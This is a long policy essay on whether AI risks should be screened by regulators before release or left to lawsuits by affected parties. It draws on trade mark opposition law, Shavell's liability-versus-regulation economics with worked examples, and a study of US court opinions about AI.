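# Which AI risks regulators should screen themselves and which to leave to affected parties

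## Two ways to catch a harmful system: official screening and challenge by those affected

Governments have two basic ways to find out that a product does harm. In official screening, a public authority examines the product on everyone's behalf, without waiting for a complaint. In party challenge, the authorities and the courts wait until somebody affected by the product objects or sues. Most legal systems use both, often for the same product. For example, an agency reviews a medicine before anyone may sell it, and a patient injured by the medicine can often still sue the maker.

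The choice is harder than usual for artificial intelligence because AI systems can do such different kinds of harm. Software that sorts job applications may reject people because of their age. A chatbot may reproduce pages of a novelist's book. A model may give a stranger usable help in making a weapon. The novelist and the job applicant both have an obvious complaint, though the applicant may never learn the reason for the rejection. Nobody in particular has a complaint about the weapon until someone uses it. Whether officials should approve "AI" in advance or leave it to the courts is therefore too broad a question for a legislator to ask, because the answer can differ from one risk to the next.

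### Who starts the review, and when

Who starts a review is a separate question from when it happens. People often confuse the two because they associate regulation with an inspector who acts early and litigation with a victim who sues late, so choosing between them looks like choosing between preventing harm and remedying it. Lawyers call review before the harm *ex ante* and review after it *ex post*, and either an authority or an affected party can start either kind.

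| | Before release (ex ante) | After release or harm (ex post) |
|---|---|---|
| **An authority starts it** | Drug approval: a company may not sell a medicine until an agency has reviewed the tests and consented | Prosecution: an attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, takes a company to court for breaking the law |
| **An affected party starts it** | Trade mark opposition: the owner of an earlier brand name objects before an office registers a similar one | Damages suit: an injured customer sues the manufacturer |

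The attorney general's case is an example of public enforcement, meaning action by a state body against a breach or harm that has already occurred. It spares the victim the cost of suing, but it comes no earlier than the victim's own suit would, so it does not help much when money and court orders cannot undo the harm. The trade mark owner, by contrast, can object before release, which costs little and prevents the whole loss, but only if the owner hears of the application in time.

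### How trade mark law divides the work

Trade mark law has the clearest split between the two methods, because a single office applies both to the same application. A trade mark is a sign, such as a name or a logo, that identifies a trader's goods or services. Registration gives the owner an exclusive right to it, and in the European Union one registration covers every member state. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/1001* (2017), the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) can refuse an application on two sorts of grounds.

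Absolute grounds concern the sign itself. For instance, the office must refuse a mark that merely describes the goods or would deceive the public about their quality. Its examiners raise these objections themselves. In July 2023 the engineering company ABB applied to register "EcoGuard" for cable ties, pipes and electrical fittings. An examiner refused because buyers would take the word to mean that the goods were environmentally friendly and gave protection, and the office's board of appeal agreed. In January 2026 the General Court, in *ABB Asea Brown Boveri Ltd v European Union Intellectual Property Office* (2026), upheld the finding that the word was descriptive. The company and the office were the only parties in court, and no rival manufacturer had to take part.

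Official screening spares rivals that trouble because a descriptive word is useful to all of them. In a January 2009 paper on absolute grounds, the United Kingdom's trade mark office traced the rule against descriptive marks to the "need to keep free" such terms for other traders. If one firm owned "EcoGuard", every current and future competitor would lose a convenient phrase. Each would lose only a little, perhaps too little to justify paying a lawyer to challenge the mark.

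That explanation does not fit every case. Dyson, the vacuum cleaner company, once tried to register a transparent dust-collecting bin, in all conceivable shapes, as a trade mark in Britain. According to *Trade mark law* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of leading judgments, the court held in 2007 that this was too unspecific to be a trade mark, because its owner could have stopped competitors from selling cleaners with any kind of clear bin. Those competitors were few and had a lot to lose, so they might well have fought the application themselves, but the British registrar had already refused it without them.

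Relative grounds concern a conflict with somebody else's earlier right, typically a similar name for similar goods. Under the regulation, the office can refuse an application on these grounds only "upon opposition" by the holder of the earlier right, who has three months from the publication of the application to file a written notice and pay a fee. The office searches its own register and tells the owners of any earlier EU marks it finds about the possible conflict. Beyond that, EUIPO's *Guidelines for Examination of European Union Trade Marks* (2025) place the onus on the owner "to be vigilant".

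Relative grounds protect the public as well as the private interests of earlier owners. Confusingly similar names can lead shoppers to buy the wrong product, and the legal test is whether the public is likely to be confused. Shoppers have no right to oppose a mark. The law relies on the earlier owner to protect them, because the owner tends to lose sales when shoppers are confused. The office screens for absolute grounds, but anyone, including consumer groups, may write in to explain why a mark should fail on those grounds, without becoming a party to the case.

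The division between screening and challenge depends on evidence as well as interest. In British law, a trade mark application made in bad faith fails on absolute grounds, so an examiner could raise the point. But the UK office wrote in its 2009 paper that examiners generally left bad faith to opponents, whose cases come with full argument and evidence. An examiner can see that a word is descriptive, but has no easy way to tell that the applicant is breaking a contract.

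### The British change of 2007

Until 2007 the British office screened for both sorts of ground. Its examiners searched the registers and blocked any new application that looked too close to an earlier mark, whether or not the earlier owner minded. They stopped doing this on 1 October 2007. Under the UK Government's *The Trade Marks (Relative Grounds) Order 2007* (2007), the registrar may refuse a mark on relative grounds only if the earlier owner objects in opposition proceedings.

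The Department of Trade and Industry's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Trade Marks (Relative Grounds) Order 2007* (2007) gave two main reasons. One was a mismatch with the European system. Since 1996 businesses had been able to register marks for the whole European Union, which then included Britain. These marks blocked British applicants even when the marks' owners had no interest in the British market, whereas the European office blocked applicants only if someone filed an opposition. The department feared that the national register would become gridlocked.

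The other reason, which has more to do with screening in general, is that officials were turning applicants away for the sake of owners who could not have objected themselves. The owner of a mark more than five years old could object to a new one only by showing that the older mark was in use, or that there was a good reason it was not. The registrar could not tell whether the marks that examiners found were in use. About 15% of applications, some 4,500 a year, failed because of earlier marks, and the department believed that a significant number of these conflicts existed on the register but not in the market.

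The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Changes to the Examination Process on Relative Grounds* explained that examiners would still search for earlier trade marks and send the applicant the results. The applicant could then withdraw, narrow the application or continue. If the applicant continued, the office would notify the owners of the earlier British marks. It would notify owners of EU-wide marks only if they had signed up and paid for the service.

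The government chose the most popular of five options, but only 43% of those who answered the consultation recommended it, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *On your marks*. The Lawyer's *Trademark changes good for lawyers, bad for owners* has the main complaint in its title. The department accepted that a typical opposition cost considerably more than answering an examiner's objection. It expected oppositions to double, from about 1,000 a year to 2,000, but thought the saving on applications that no longer failed would at least cover the extra cost. The change also meant that only the owner of an earlier mark could object because of it. Previously anyone could, as Out-Law noted in *New restrictions on opposing a trade mark application*.

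A year later the trade mark weblog Class 46 published early figures from Allan James of the UK office in *Change in UK relative grounds practice* (2008). Owners were opposing fewer than 6% of published applications. That was just over twice the old rate of opposition, much as the department had predicted, but only a fifth of the earlier combined rate of objections from owners and examiners. Applications to cancel registered marks had not risen.

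So roughly four in five objections disappeared once an official no longer made them. Perhaps the owners had never minded, or perhaps some minded but were put off by the cost. The cancellation figure favours the first explanation, since an owner who had missed the deadline could still have asked the office to strike the new mark off. But this evidence is weak, because it covers a single year, comes from the office that made the change, and doesn't measure whether shoppers were buying the wrong goods. Where applicants answered an opposition, twice as many cases went into a "cooling-off" period as went straight to a defence, which gave the two firms a chance to agree to share the market. Such a deal suits both firms but may not suit their customers, who have no part in the negotiation.

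The British office still searched every register for each new application, which would be expensive for owners to do themselves, but it stopped deciding whether a conflict mattered, which owners could judge better. Searching for conflicts and then notifying the people affected is therefore a third option for an authority, and it is cheaper than full approval.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists call the two methods "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) drew this distinction in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, which asked how the United States Congress controls government agencies when it seems to spend so little effort watching them. In police patrol oversight, Congress looks for trouble itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In fire alarm oversight, it sets up a system that lets citizens and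 interest groups watch the agencies. Magazinnik's lecture notes, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, list what such a system needs: access to information, the right to challenge an agency's decisions in court, and help for people who want to act together.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms because they want to be re-elected, and so look for credit and avoid blame. A patrol takes up hours on matters that no voter cares about. An alarm lets legislators be seen helping a constituent with a grievance, and leaves interest groups to do most of the monitoring. They concluded that a Congress that rarely patrols may still have its agencies well under control. An agency that expects somebody to raise the alarm also has a reason to behave beforehand.

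The argument needs some care when applied to AI, because McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about lawmakers who supervise officials, and here officials or courts supervise companies. The point about cost carries over fairly easily. The point about credit applies mainly to the legislators who decide which system to build, and it is a reason to be a little suspicious of their choice. It explains why alarms attract politicians, but it doesn't show that alarms catch the worst harms. Legislators get no credit for dealing with a harm that no constituent has noticed, so they have the least reason to fund patrols where nobody will raise an alarm.

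Later work in the same tradition found other weaknesses. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, accepted that direct monitoring takes time that legislators could use for something else, but pointed out that an outside informant may have reasons to mislead. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, added that those who raise alarms are by definition people with a stake in the outcome. In the case Bawn discusses, an organised group such as an industry's producers already understands what a proposed rule would do, while unorganised consumers would have to spend money to find out. Any legislature can apply Bawn's remedy, which is to make complaining cheaper for the groups it wants to hear from.

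### The legal right to complain

A person who knows and cares about a harm still needs standing and a cause of action to sue over it. Standing is the right to bring that particular case. Courts usually require people to have a concrete injury of their own, so someone who is merely alarmed by a company's conduct cannot sue over it. A cause of action is a legal wrong on which the claim can rest. Without one, the court has no claim to decide, even if the harm is real and painful.

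Trade mark opposition has rough equivalents of a lack of standing and a lack of a cause of action. A shopper who bought the wrong brand cannot oppose the new mark, because only the holder of an earlier right may do so. A holder whose only objection is that they dislike the newcomer's logo may file an opposition but will lose it, because dislike is not among the grounds in the regulation.

Some statutes can be enforced only by officials. Suppose a law requires employers to test hiring software for bias but allows only the attorney general to enforce it. An applicant rejected by untested software cannot sue under that law, however clear the breach. To allow such suits, the law would need a private right of action, a clause that lets individuals sue as well as officials. By including or omitting this clause, legislators largely decide whether the people affected by a harmful system can challenge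 it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, write software or answer a question about chemistry, depending on what its user asks. Before a frontier model is released, nobody can list the people it will affect, which complicates any system that relies on those people to raise challenges. The British trade mark office could write to the owner of an earlier mark because the owner's name was on a register, and the owner had sales to protect and a legal right to object. Some of the people whom AI harms are in nearly as good a position. Others will not know that anything has happened to them, will each have lost too little to act, or will find out too late for it to matter. The next question is which AI risks nobody would raise if the authority did not look for them.

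## Test whether a risk has a challenger

An authority can safely leave a risk to the people it affects only if one of them is likely to act. A motivated challenger is someone who knows of a harm, gains enough from acting to make it worthwhile, and has the legal right to act. Since the 1980s, economists have studied when such challengers can restrain a dangerous activity. Their examples are mostly fires, pollution and power stations, but the reasoning applies fairly well to AI. Much of that reasoning goes back to Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School.

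### Four things that decide between suits and rules

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways of making people careful. Under liability, anyone who causes harm may have to pay damages to a victim who sues. Under regulation, an authority sets safety rules and enforces them whether or not anything has gone wrong. Liability therefore relies on affected parties to bring a challenge after the harm, while regulation has officials screen for risks before it.

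According to Shavell, the choice between regulation and liability depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to run.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of someone who chops down a tree in the back yard and hits the neighbour's garage. No authority could know much about that tree, so it makes sense to let the owner decide how careful to be and pay for any damage. Officials are more likely to know more than the people involved when assessing a risk takes medical or ecological expertise.

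Two of the other determinants can weaken liability. A hotel fire or a collapsing dam can do more damage than its owner could pay for. A polluter may avoid being sued because the harm is hard to trace, takes years to appear, or affects each victim too little to be worth hiring a lawyer. Cost tends to favour liability, since courts act only after someone has been harmed, while an authority has to pay its inspectors whether or not anyone is harmed.

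Shavell thought societies had by and large chosen sensibly in leaving everyday accidents mainly to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. He offered this only as a rough hypothesis, and accepted that pressure from interest groups also affects what governments regulate.

### What a developer leaves out of its calculation

Shavell's model turns these points into a sum that a company might do when it decides how much to spend on safety. Let x be its spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm that an accident would do. Society wants the lowest possible total of precautions and expected harm:

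x + p(x)·h

A company that worries only about the courts minimises something else:

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that a company that has done harm will be sued, and y is the value of its assets. The term min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y, because a court cannot collect more than the company has. If a suit is certain and the company can pay in full, the two sums are equal. Otherwise the company underestimates the harm and spends too little on preventing it.

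Suppose an AI developer can buy a safeguard for $2m a year that cuts the yearly chance of a $100m harm from 5% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $5m to $1m a year. This $4m reduction exceeds the safeguard's $2m cost, so society should want the developer to buy it. The developer, however, will compare the $2m with the damages it expects to avoid paying. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Illustration | Developer's expected saving in damages | Does it buy? |
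|---|---|---|
| Every harm leads to a suit, and the developer can pay $100m | 4% × $100m = $4m | Yes |
| Only 30% of harms lead to a suit | 4% × 30% × $100m = $1.2m | No |
| Every harm leads to a suit, but the developer owns only $40m | 4% × $40m = $1.6m | No |
| Only 30% lead to a suit, and the developer owns only $40m | 4% × 30% × $40m = $0.48m | No |

Liability can be imperfect and still lead the developer to buy the safeguard. A developer that can pay in full will buy it if at least half of all harms lead to a suit, and one that is certain to face a suit will buy it if it has at least $50m in assets. Liability has this margin only because the safeguard is so cheap relative to the harm it prevents. At $3.5m, the safeguard would still be worth having, but a developer that can pay in full would buy it only if it expected a suit after nearly nine in ten harms.

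The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The more common rule is negligence, under which it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. By buying the safeguard, the developer with $40m would then save an expected 5% × $40m, or $2m, which is exactly the safeguard's price, so it might or might not buy. The developer that faces a suit after only 30% of harms would save $1.5m and still not buy. Under negligence, the court also has to work out what proper care would have been, which could be difficult for a kind of AI system that has only existed for a year or two.

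### Why Shavell recommends using both

A safety rule applies to poor companies and to those that nobody would sue, so it avoids both problems in the table. Regulation's weakness in Shavell's model is that only the company itself knows how much harm it could do. The regulator knows just the range across all companies and has to set one standard to suit the average. The safer companies then spend too much on care and the more dangerous ones too little.

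In Shavell's example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company. If the regulator acts alone, the best single standard makes each company spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than that standard when companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, but worse when they have $60,000 and a 50% chance.

In general, though, it is best to use both a standard and liability. The standard sets a minimum for companies that would otherwise do very little, and the prospect of a suit leads the more dangerous ones to do more than the minimum. Suits can also allow a lower standard. With $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of suit, the best standard falls from $86.12 to $70 and affects only companies that could do less than about $13,000 of harm. But with $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of suit, liability adds nothing, because no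 company does more than the standard requires. The standard is also unnecessary if suit is certain and every company can pay in full.

The minimum mainly affects the safest companies, which is a bit odd, and I doubt this part of the result would hold for AI. In the model, every company has the same assets and the same chance of being sued. A company's care stops rising once the harm it could do exceeds its assets, so a large group of companies that could do catastrophic damage would need the standard most.

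Shavell also considered a regulator who knows something about a danger that companies don't. If companies underestimate a risk, the threat of having to pay for the harm won't make them careful enough, but a standard can require the additional care. A government might have such knowledge if, for instance, its intelligence agencies knew what a terrorist group still needed to learn to build a weapon.

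### Companies that cannot pay

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause. Shavell's 1986 paper gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability just like one that creates a $30,000 liability. Similarly, if an electricity company with assets of $100m is thinking of building a nuclear plant, an accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only its $100m. It may therefore spend too little on safety, and may build a plant that it should not have built.

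Insurance doesn't solve this by itself, because such parties have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses the victim would otherwise bear.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, objected that the judgment-proof problem applies mainly to small firms, whereas governments often regulate large corporations with plenty of money and access to insurance. This is a fair point about why regulation exists, and it matters for AI because a small firm can build a product on a large company's model. The large company could probably pay for most ordinary injuries the product causes, but the small one perhaps could not. However, even a very rich developer could not pay for a large enough disaster, which is why people disagree so much about liability for AI catastrophes.

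### Victims and rivals who stay at home

The following example, which again uses invented figures, shows where q comes from by considering the decision from the challenger's side.

Suppose an AI pricing tool overcharges a million people by $20 each, and a suit would cost $500,000. The total loss is $20m, forty times the cost of the suit, but nobody sues because nobody will spend $500,000 to recover $20. This is a diffuse harm, one spread so thinly over many people that none of them gains by suing alone. The victims may be angry about the $20 and still be right not to sue. *Smart Instrument Mixes to Deal with Legal but Unhealthy Products and Services* (Faure, Visscher and Weber, 2021) uses the standard term "rational apathy" for this attitude.

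Businesses have more at stake, but they can fail to act too. Suppose that ten firms would each gain $200,000 from a successful challenge to a competitor's misleading AI product, and that the challenge would cost $500,000. Together they would gain $2m, but no firm will act alone, since it would lose $300,000. Three firms could split the cost and come out about $33,000 ahead each, but a firm that stayed out would keep the full $200,000. Each firm would therefore rather free-ride, which means leaving the challenge to others because all will share its benefits. Ten firms may overcome this problem, for example through a trade association, but a million strangers are much less likely to.

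Total harm is a poor guide to whether anyone will sue. One firm with $600,000 at stake is more likely to sue than ten firms with $200,000 each, even though the ten together have more than three times as much at stake.

Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives a more general reason not to expect the right number of suits. Victims sue for the money, whereas society benefits from the care that the threat of suits induces. Suppose a company could prevent a harm for a hundredth of what the harm would cost, but suing would cost victims more than the harm. Nobody will sue, so the company won't take the precaution. If victims did have a reason to sue, the company would take the precaution and there would be no suit. There can also be too many suits. Under strict liability, victims may sue even when no precaution would make a difference, and the legal costs then do nothing to improve safety.

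Rivals also have mixed motives, because a firm that gains $200,000 from blocking a competitor's product gains it whether the product is dangerous or merely better. If a challenger is motivated, a court will therefore probably hear about a problem, but it still has to decide whether the problem is real.

### Six questions to ask about a risk

These considerations suggest six questions, which a legislator can put to each AI risk in turn:

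1. Would anyone notice the harm?
2. Is one party's stake larger than the cost of acting?
3. Does that party have standing and a cause of action?
4. Can it prove who caused the harm?
5. Can the defendant pay?
6. Would the challenge come before the harm is irreversible?

In Shavell's formula, q depends mainly on whether victims notice the harm, have enough at stake, have the right to sue and can prove their case. All four have to go the victim's way before a company pays anything, so if each does 80% of the time, independently of the others, the company pays for only about 41% of the harms it does. In the first illustration, under strict liability, that is too few to make the developer buy the safeguard. One bad answer can outweigh five good ones, since it makes no difference how rich the defendant is if nobody ever notices the harm.

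The question about payment corresponds to y. The question about irreversible harm has no counterpart in the formula and needs the most care. A suit that comes too late for one victim can still protect others, because the prospect of having to pay gives companies a reason to be careful. Road deaths are irreversible, and the law still relies partly on suits to make drivers careful. Irreversibility is a strong argument for screening when the threat of a suit is also weak, perhaps because no company could pay or because none expects the harm. It is also a strong argument when even one occurrence would be intolerable, because deterring most developers would not be enough.

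### Which failures the law can repair

Lack of a legal right is the easiest failure to fix, because the legislature created most of the problem. It can define a new legal wrong and let private parties sue over it, although a court may still require a concrete injury.

The law can also do a lot to help parties with small stakes sue. If the million overcharged customers can sue together, they spend $500,000 to recover $20m, or 50 cents each to recover $20. If the loser had to pay the winner's costs, any of the ten firms that was sure of winning would sue. A firm with only an even chance still wouldn't, because its expected costs would be at least $250,000 and its expected gain $100,000.

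The law can instead rely on public enforcement. An attorney general could bring the overcharging case for the same $500,000 without a personal stake, and nobody would have to examine the pricing tool before release. Small stakes are therefore a weak argument for pre-release screening when people can see the harm, the company can pay for it and money can put it right.

When victims sue only some of the time, courts can raise damages to make up for the missing suits. Shavell's 2008 article sets damages at the harm, h, divided by the chance of liability, q. In the first illustration, where 30% of harms lead to a suit, damages of about $333m for a $100m harm would restore the full incentive. But a developer with $100m cannot pay $333m, so raising damages makes the judgment-proof problem worse.

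Harms that the affected people don't notice are harder to deal with. If somebody already has the information, the law can make them pass it on, much as the British trade mark office tells owners about possible conflicts. An employer could be required to tell applicants that software had rejected them, and on what grounds. But a single applicant may still be unable to see a bias that only shows up across thousands of applications, so someone also needs access to the employer's records. If the developer doesn't know about the harm either, there is nothing to disclose until somebody looks for it.

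Proof of causation is similar. The law can require companies to keep records, or make the company show that it was not responsible. It can also divide damages among several companies in proportion to the chance that each caused the harm. None of this helps much if the evidence never existed. Shavell's 1983 paper mentions a worker with lung cancer, which might come from the workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. An inspector can avoid this problem by checking whether a factory has installed a filter, which doesn't require knowing whose cancer the filter would prevent.

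Shavell's 1986 paper finds drawbacks in every remedy for companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Compulsory insurance works well if insurers can see how careful a company is, but can backfire if they can't. Minimum asset requirements shut out firms that ought to be allowed to operate. For example, a chemical plant might be capable of causing millions of dollars of damage, but so rarely that the expected loss is only $100,000. A firm that could afford the $100,000 but not the millions would have to close. Making a parent company or shareholders liable as well helps if they have money of their own and some control over the risk. Criminal penalties can deter managers who have no assets to lose, but they are expensive to impose.

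Shavell also lists direct regulation of safety. Its value depends on whether the authority can write sensible rules. Even then, a company that follows the rules pays nothing for the danger that remains, so it may still engage in an activity that is not worth the risk.

Insurance and parent companies increase the money available to pay damages, but no financial fix can fully cover a harm larger than the combined wealth of everyone a court could reasonably hold responsible.

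If a harm is irreversible, leaving challenges to affected parties can work only if they can bring them before the harm happens. A legislature can let people object before release, or let courts stop a release that threatens someone with serious injury. This works when the threatened person can be identified and hears about the release in time, like the novelist whose book a chatbot reproduces. It doesn't help the future victim of an attack by an unknown user of a model. Changing the rules on standing would let other people sue on the victim's behalf, but they still wouldn't know which model to sue over.

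The harms that law cannot repair are therefore those that nobody will find without deliberate testing, those whose cause leaves no evidence, those too large for anyone to pay for, and irreversible ones whose victims cannot be identified beforehand. Any one of these is a good reason to consider official screening, but not a sufficient one, because officials may do no better. They need a test that reveals the danger, or at least a precaution they know to be worthwhile, because without either, an approval process will mainly produce paperwork.

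### The cost of checking everyone

Screening has a basic disadvantage even when officials are competent, because they have to look at everyone, while courts look only at cases in which something has gone wrong. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, used an example about restaurants to show how large the difference can be.

A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts a restaurant's long-term chance of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so the sprinklers prevent $3,000 of expected harm and are worth installing. Suppose finding out whether a restaurant has them costs $500. If inspectors visit every restaurant, enforcement costs $500 each. If a court checks only after a fire, enforcement costs an average of $5 per restaurant, because only 1% of restaurants with sprinklers have a fire. Restaurants still install the sprinklers,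 because without them they would face a 4% chance of paying $100,000.

Suits cost society less than even random inspections. With a $100,000 fine, a 2% chance of inspection is just enough to make a restaurant spend the $2,000 on sprinklers, and enforcement then costs only $10 per restaurant. But the chance of an inspection stays the same after the restaurant installs sprinklers, while the chance of a suit falls from 4% to 1%. The 4% chance gives the restaurant a reason to install them, and society then pays for suits only at the 1% rate.

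The same calculation for AI might run as follows, again with invented figures. Screening 1,000 systems at $50,000 each costs $50m. If those systems lead to ten suits at $1m each, the suits cost $10m. Each suit costs twenty times as much as a screening, but the total is a fifth as large because there are so few suits. The two methods would cost the same if there were fifty suits.

That comparison covers only the cost of enforcement. If screening prevented a single $100m harm that the threat of suits would not have deterred, it would more than repay the extra $40m. But the $50m leaves out the cost of delaying the 1,000 systems, most of which may be harmless. A sensible authority would try to screen only where the six questions show an unrepairable failure. If that were true of 40 of the 1,000 systems, screening them would cost $2m, and the ten suits could deal with the rest.

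Shavell was clear that the cost advantage depends on assumptions. In his example the courts make no mistakes, a court's check costs no more than an inspector's, victims can prove causation and restaurants can pay. A restaurant with only $10,000 would have an expected liability of $400, too little to persuade it to buy the sprinklers. A fine it could afford would still persuade it if inspectors were certain to come. Suits are also expensive in practice, and Shavell's 2008 article cited estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for each dollar a victim receives.

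The saving comes mainly from when the check happens and has little to do with who starts it. As Shavell noted, an agency that investigates only after a fire gets much the same advantage as a court. So the argument supports review after harm occurs, and it justifies an attorney general's suit about as well as a victim's.

For some products, screening and lawsuits may both add little. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued that the case for letting injured customers sue is weak for a wide range of products, because firms that harm their customers lose sales and safety regulations often apply already. This argument seems right for a chatbot that gives its subscribers bad recipes. It is much less reassuring when the buyer and the victim are different people, since an employer that buys biased hiring software may be satisfied with it.

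### Whether a company that passes should be safe from suits

If a legislature screens some systems, it has to decide whether approval should protect a developer from later lawsuits. Shavell argued in 2012 that it should not. Because checking everyone is expensive, it makes sense for regulators to check a short list of important precautions and leave the rest to the courts. A fire code may well omit paper decorations next to hot halogen lamps, but a court can consider them after a fire. The omission doesn't mean that officials considered the decorations and thought them safe.

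Schwartzstein and Shleifer are more sympathetic to the developer. Courts make mistakes, so a company may hold back a safe and useful product for fear that a court will call it unsafe. An official finding of safety can reduce that fear. In their model, a company that the regulator has found to be safe should be exempt from damages when its product's benefits to society are large enough, and should pay reduced damages when they are smaller. They suggest that a full exemption might suit vaccines but not aircraft.

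Shavell worries about precautions that nobody checked, while Schwartzstein and Shleifer worry that companies won't release good products. Their argument depends on a company capturing less of a product's benefit than society does, and on the government being unable to make up the difference with a subsidy. I would want evidence that the threat of suits is holding back valuable AI systems before granting companies full protection from liability, especially since a screen for weapons knowledge doesn't test whether the same model defames people.

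Regulators may also screen badly. Faure and colleagues applied Shavell's determinants to products such as tobacco, which are legal but unhealthy. Knowledge, inability to pay and the difficulty of suing all favoured regulation, and only cost weighed against it. But they warned that a well-organised industry can persuade regulators to set lenient rules or none, particularly when the victims are scattered and badly informed, so they wanted to keep liability as a supplement. Such victims are also the least likely to sue, so a right to sue is a useful backup only where the earlier questions have reasonably good answers. Court records are one way to find out which AI harms meet that condition in practice.

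## Check the test against who actually sues over AI

If the six questions work, courts should see many AI disputes in which somebody knows of the harm, has a lot at stake and holds a clear legal right, and few others. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, July 2026) allows a rough check. It examines 559 opinions, which are judges' written explanations of their rulings, from US federal courts.

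They searched GovInfo, the US government's official document repository, for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and kept only opinions that used the search term in the first ten pages. The final search, on 25 April 2026, found 727 opinions. One researcher read them all and discarded 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. The team developed its categories on small batches of opinions, then used OpenAI's GPT-5 model to sort the rest. A hand check of 50 opinions gave an agreement score of 0.86 for topics, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

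Of the 559 opinions, 342 were about AI itself. In the other 217, nobody was suing over AI. Typically, a litigant had used a chatbot to write court papers and the judge was unhappy with the result.

The paper calculates each topic's share from all 559 opinions in its text but from 469 in its summary table. The 469 is probably a mistake, since it is the total you get if the 217 opinions about court papers are entered as 127. The third column of percentages below uses the 342 opinions that aren't about court papers, which is the most useful total for finding out who sues over AI.

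| Topic | Opinions | Share of 559 | Share of 469 | Share of 342 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.15% | 28.79% | 39.5% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.39% | 18.34% | 25.1% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.69% | 9.17% | 12.6% |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 | 6.80% | 8.10% | 11.1% |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 | 3.94% | 4.69% | 6.4% |
| Anti-competitive conduct | 18 | 3.22% | 3.84% | 5.3% |

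### Who sued whom

Individuals sued in 150 of the 342 opinions, companies in 138, and government bodies in only 21. Of the 150 brought by individuals, 37 were class actions, in which one suit covers many people with similar claims. Individuals sued mainly over consumer protection, and companies mainly over intellectual property. Companies were the defendants in 265 of the opinions.

Only 29 of the 135 intellectual property opinions set someone affected by an AI system, such as a writer or artist, against its owner. In 57, one AI owner was suing another, and in 39 an owner was suing a user of AI. In one dispute between owners, Samsara accused a competitor, Motive, of opening fake customer accounts to copy its patented dashcam technology. A company in Samsara's position watches its market closely, has sales to protect and already owns the right it is suing over, so the test would predict a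 suit.

In the 22 discrimination opinions, by contrast, nearly all of the plaintiffs were people affected by someone else's AI system. Such people usually know much less about the system than a competitor would.

### Harms that rarely reach court

Yu and colleagues compared the base set of 469 opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures. The database held just under 1,000 incidents when they copied it in March 2026.

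Intellectual property made up 28.79% of those opinions, while the nearest incident category, the devaluation of human effort, had two incidents, or 0.20%. The gap comes mostly from differences in definition. People who collect AI incidents look for things that went wrong, not for disputes such as a patent case between two dashcam makers.

The gap for discrimination is more informative because the incident and opinion categories cover much the same thing. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 14.88% of incidents but 4.69% of the 469 opinions. With 342 as the base, the share is 6.4%, still less than half the share of incidents. The researchers suggest the share is low because intent is hard to prove against an opaque algorithm and because victims' circumstances often differ too much for a class action. Intent is probably the smaller problem in hiring, since American employment law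 also allows some claims over unintended effects.

System failures made up 26.42% of incidents but had no clear counterpart among the court opinions. They may still reach court under another label, because "system failure" describes what went wrong with the machine, whereas courts classify the resulting injury under a legal wrong such as negligence.

Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, another 8.50% of incidents, also had no clear counterpart, probably in large part for lack of a legal claim. The League of Women Voters of New Hampshire sued over automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice, but it relied on a federal law about telephone calls. The same fake recording on a website would not have broken that law.

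The researchers' initial list of policy problems included safety certification, but they found no cases about it. Federal law has no general safety certificate for AI, so there was nothing to sue over. Negligence law also generally requires actual harm, so even an alarming near miss seldom gives anyone a case.

These findings are suggestive at best. The study leaves out state courts, which hear many injury claims, and its search terms miss opinions that refer only to an "algorithm". Opinions are also a poor measure of the number of disputes, since a long lawsuit may produce several and one that settles quickly may produce none. Only one person matched the incident categories to the legal ones.

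The incident database has its own bias, because it relies heavily on news reports. Reporters may cover a chatbot that insults a customer but never hear about a scoring system that quietly marks down older applicants. Harms that nobody notices are missing from both sides of the comparison, so the comparison probably understates how many AI harms go unchallenged.

### What a missing suit can mean

If a regulator finds no lawsuits over some kind of AI system, the system may be harmless, or its victims may not know they were harmed. They may be settling privately or going to arbitration, a private hearing that many contracts require in place of a court. Or they may have no legal claim. The regulator can check several sources to find out which explanation applies.

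The only good way to show that there is no harm is to test a sample of the systems. If the tests find harm, the regulator can tell some of the people affected and see what they do. Something like this happened in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over software that screens job applications. A court agreed that the plaintiffs could notify other applicants who might have an age claim, and more than 15,000 joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Joining is easy and doesn't prove an injury, but thousands of people were evidently willing to complain once somebody told them they could.

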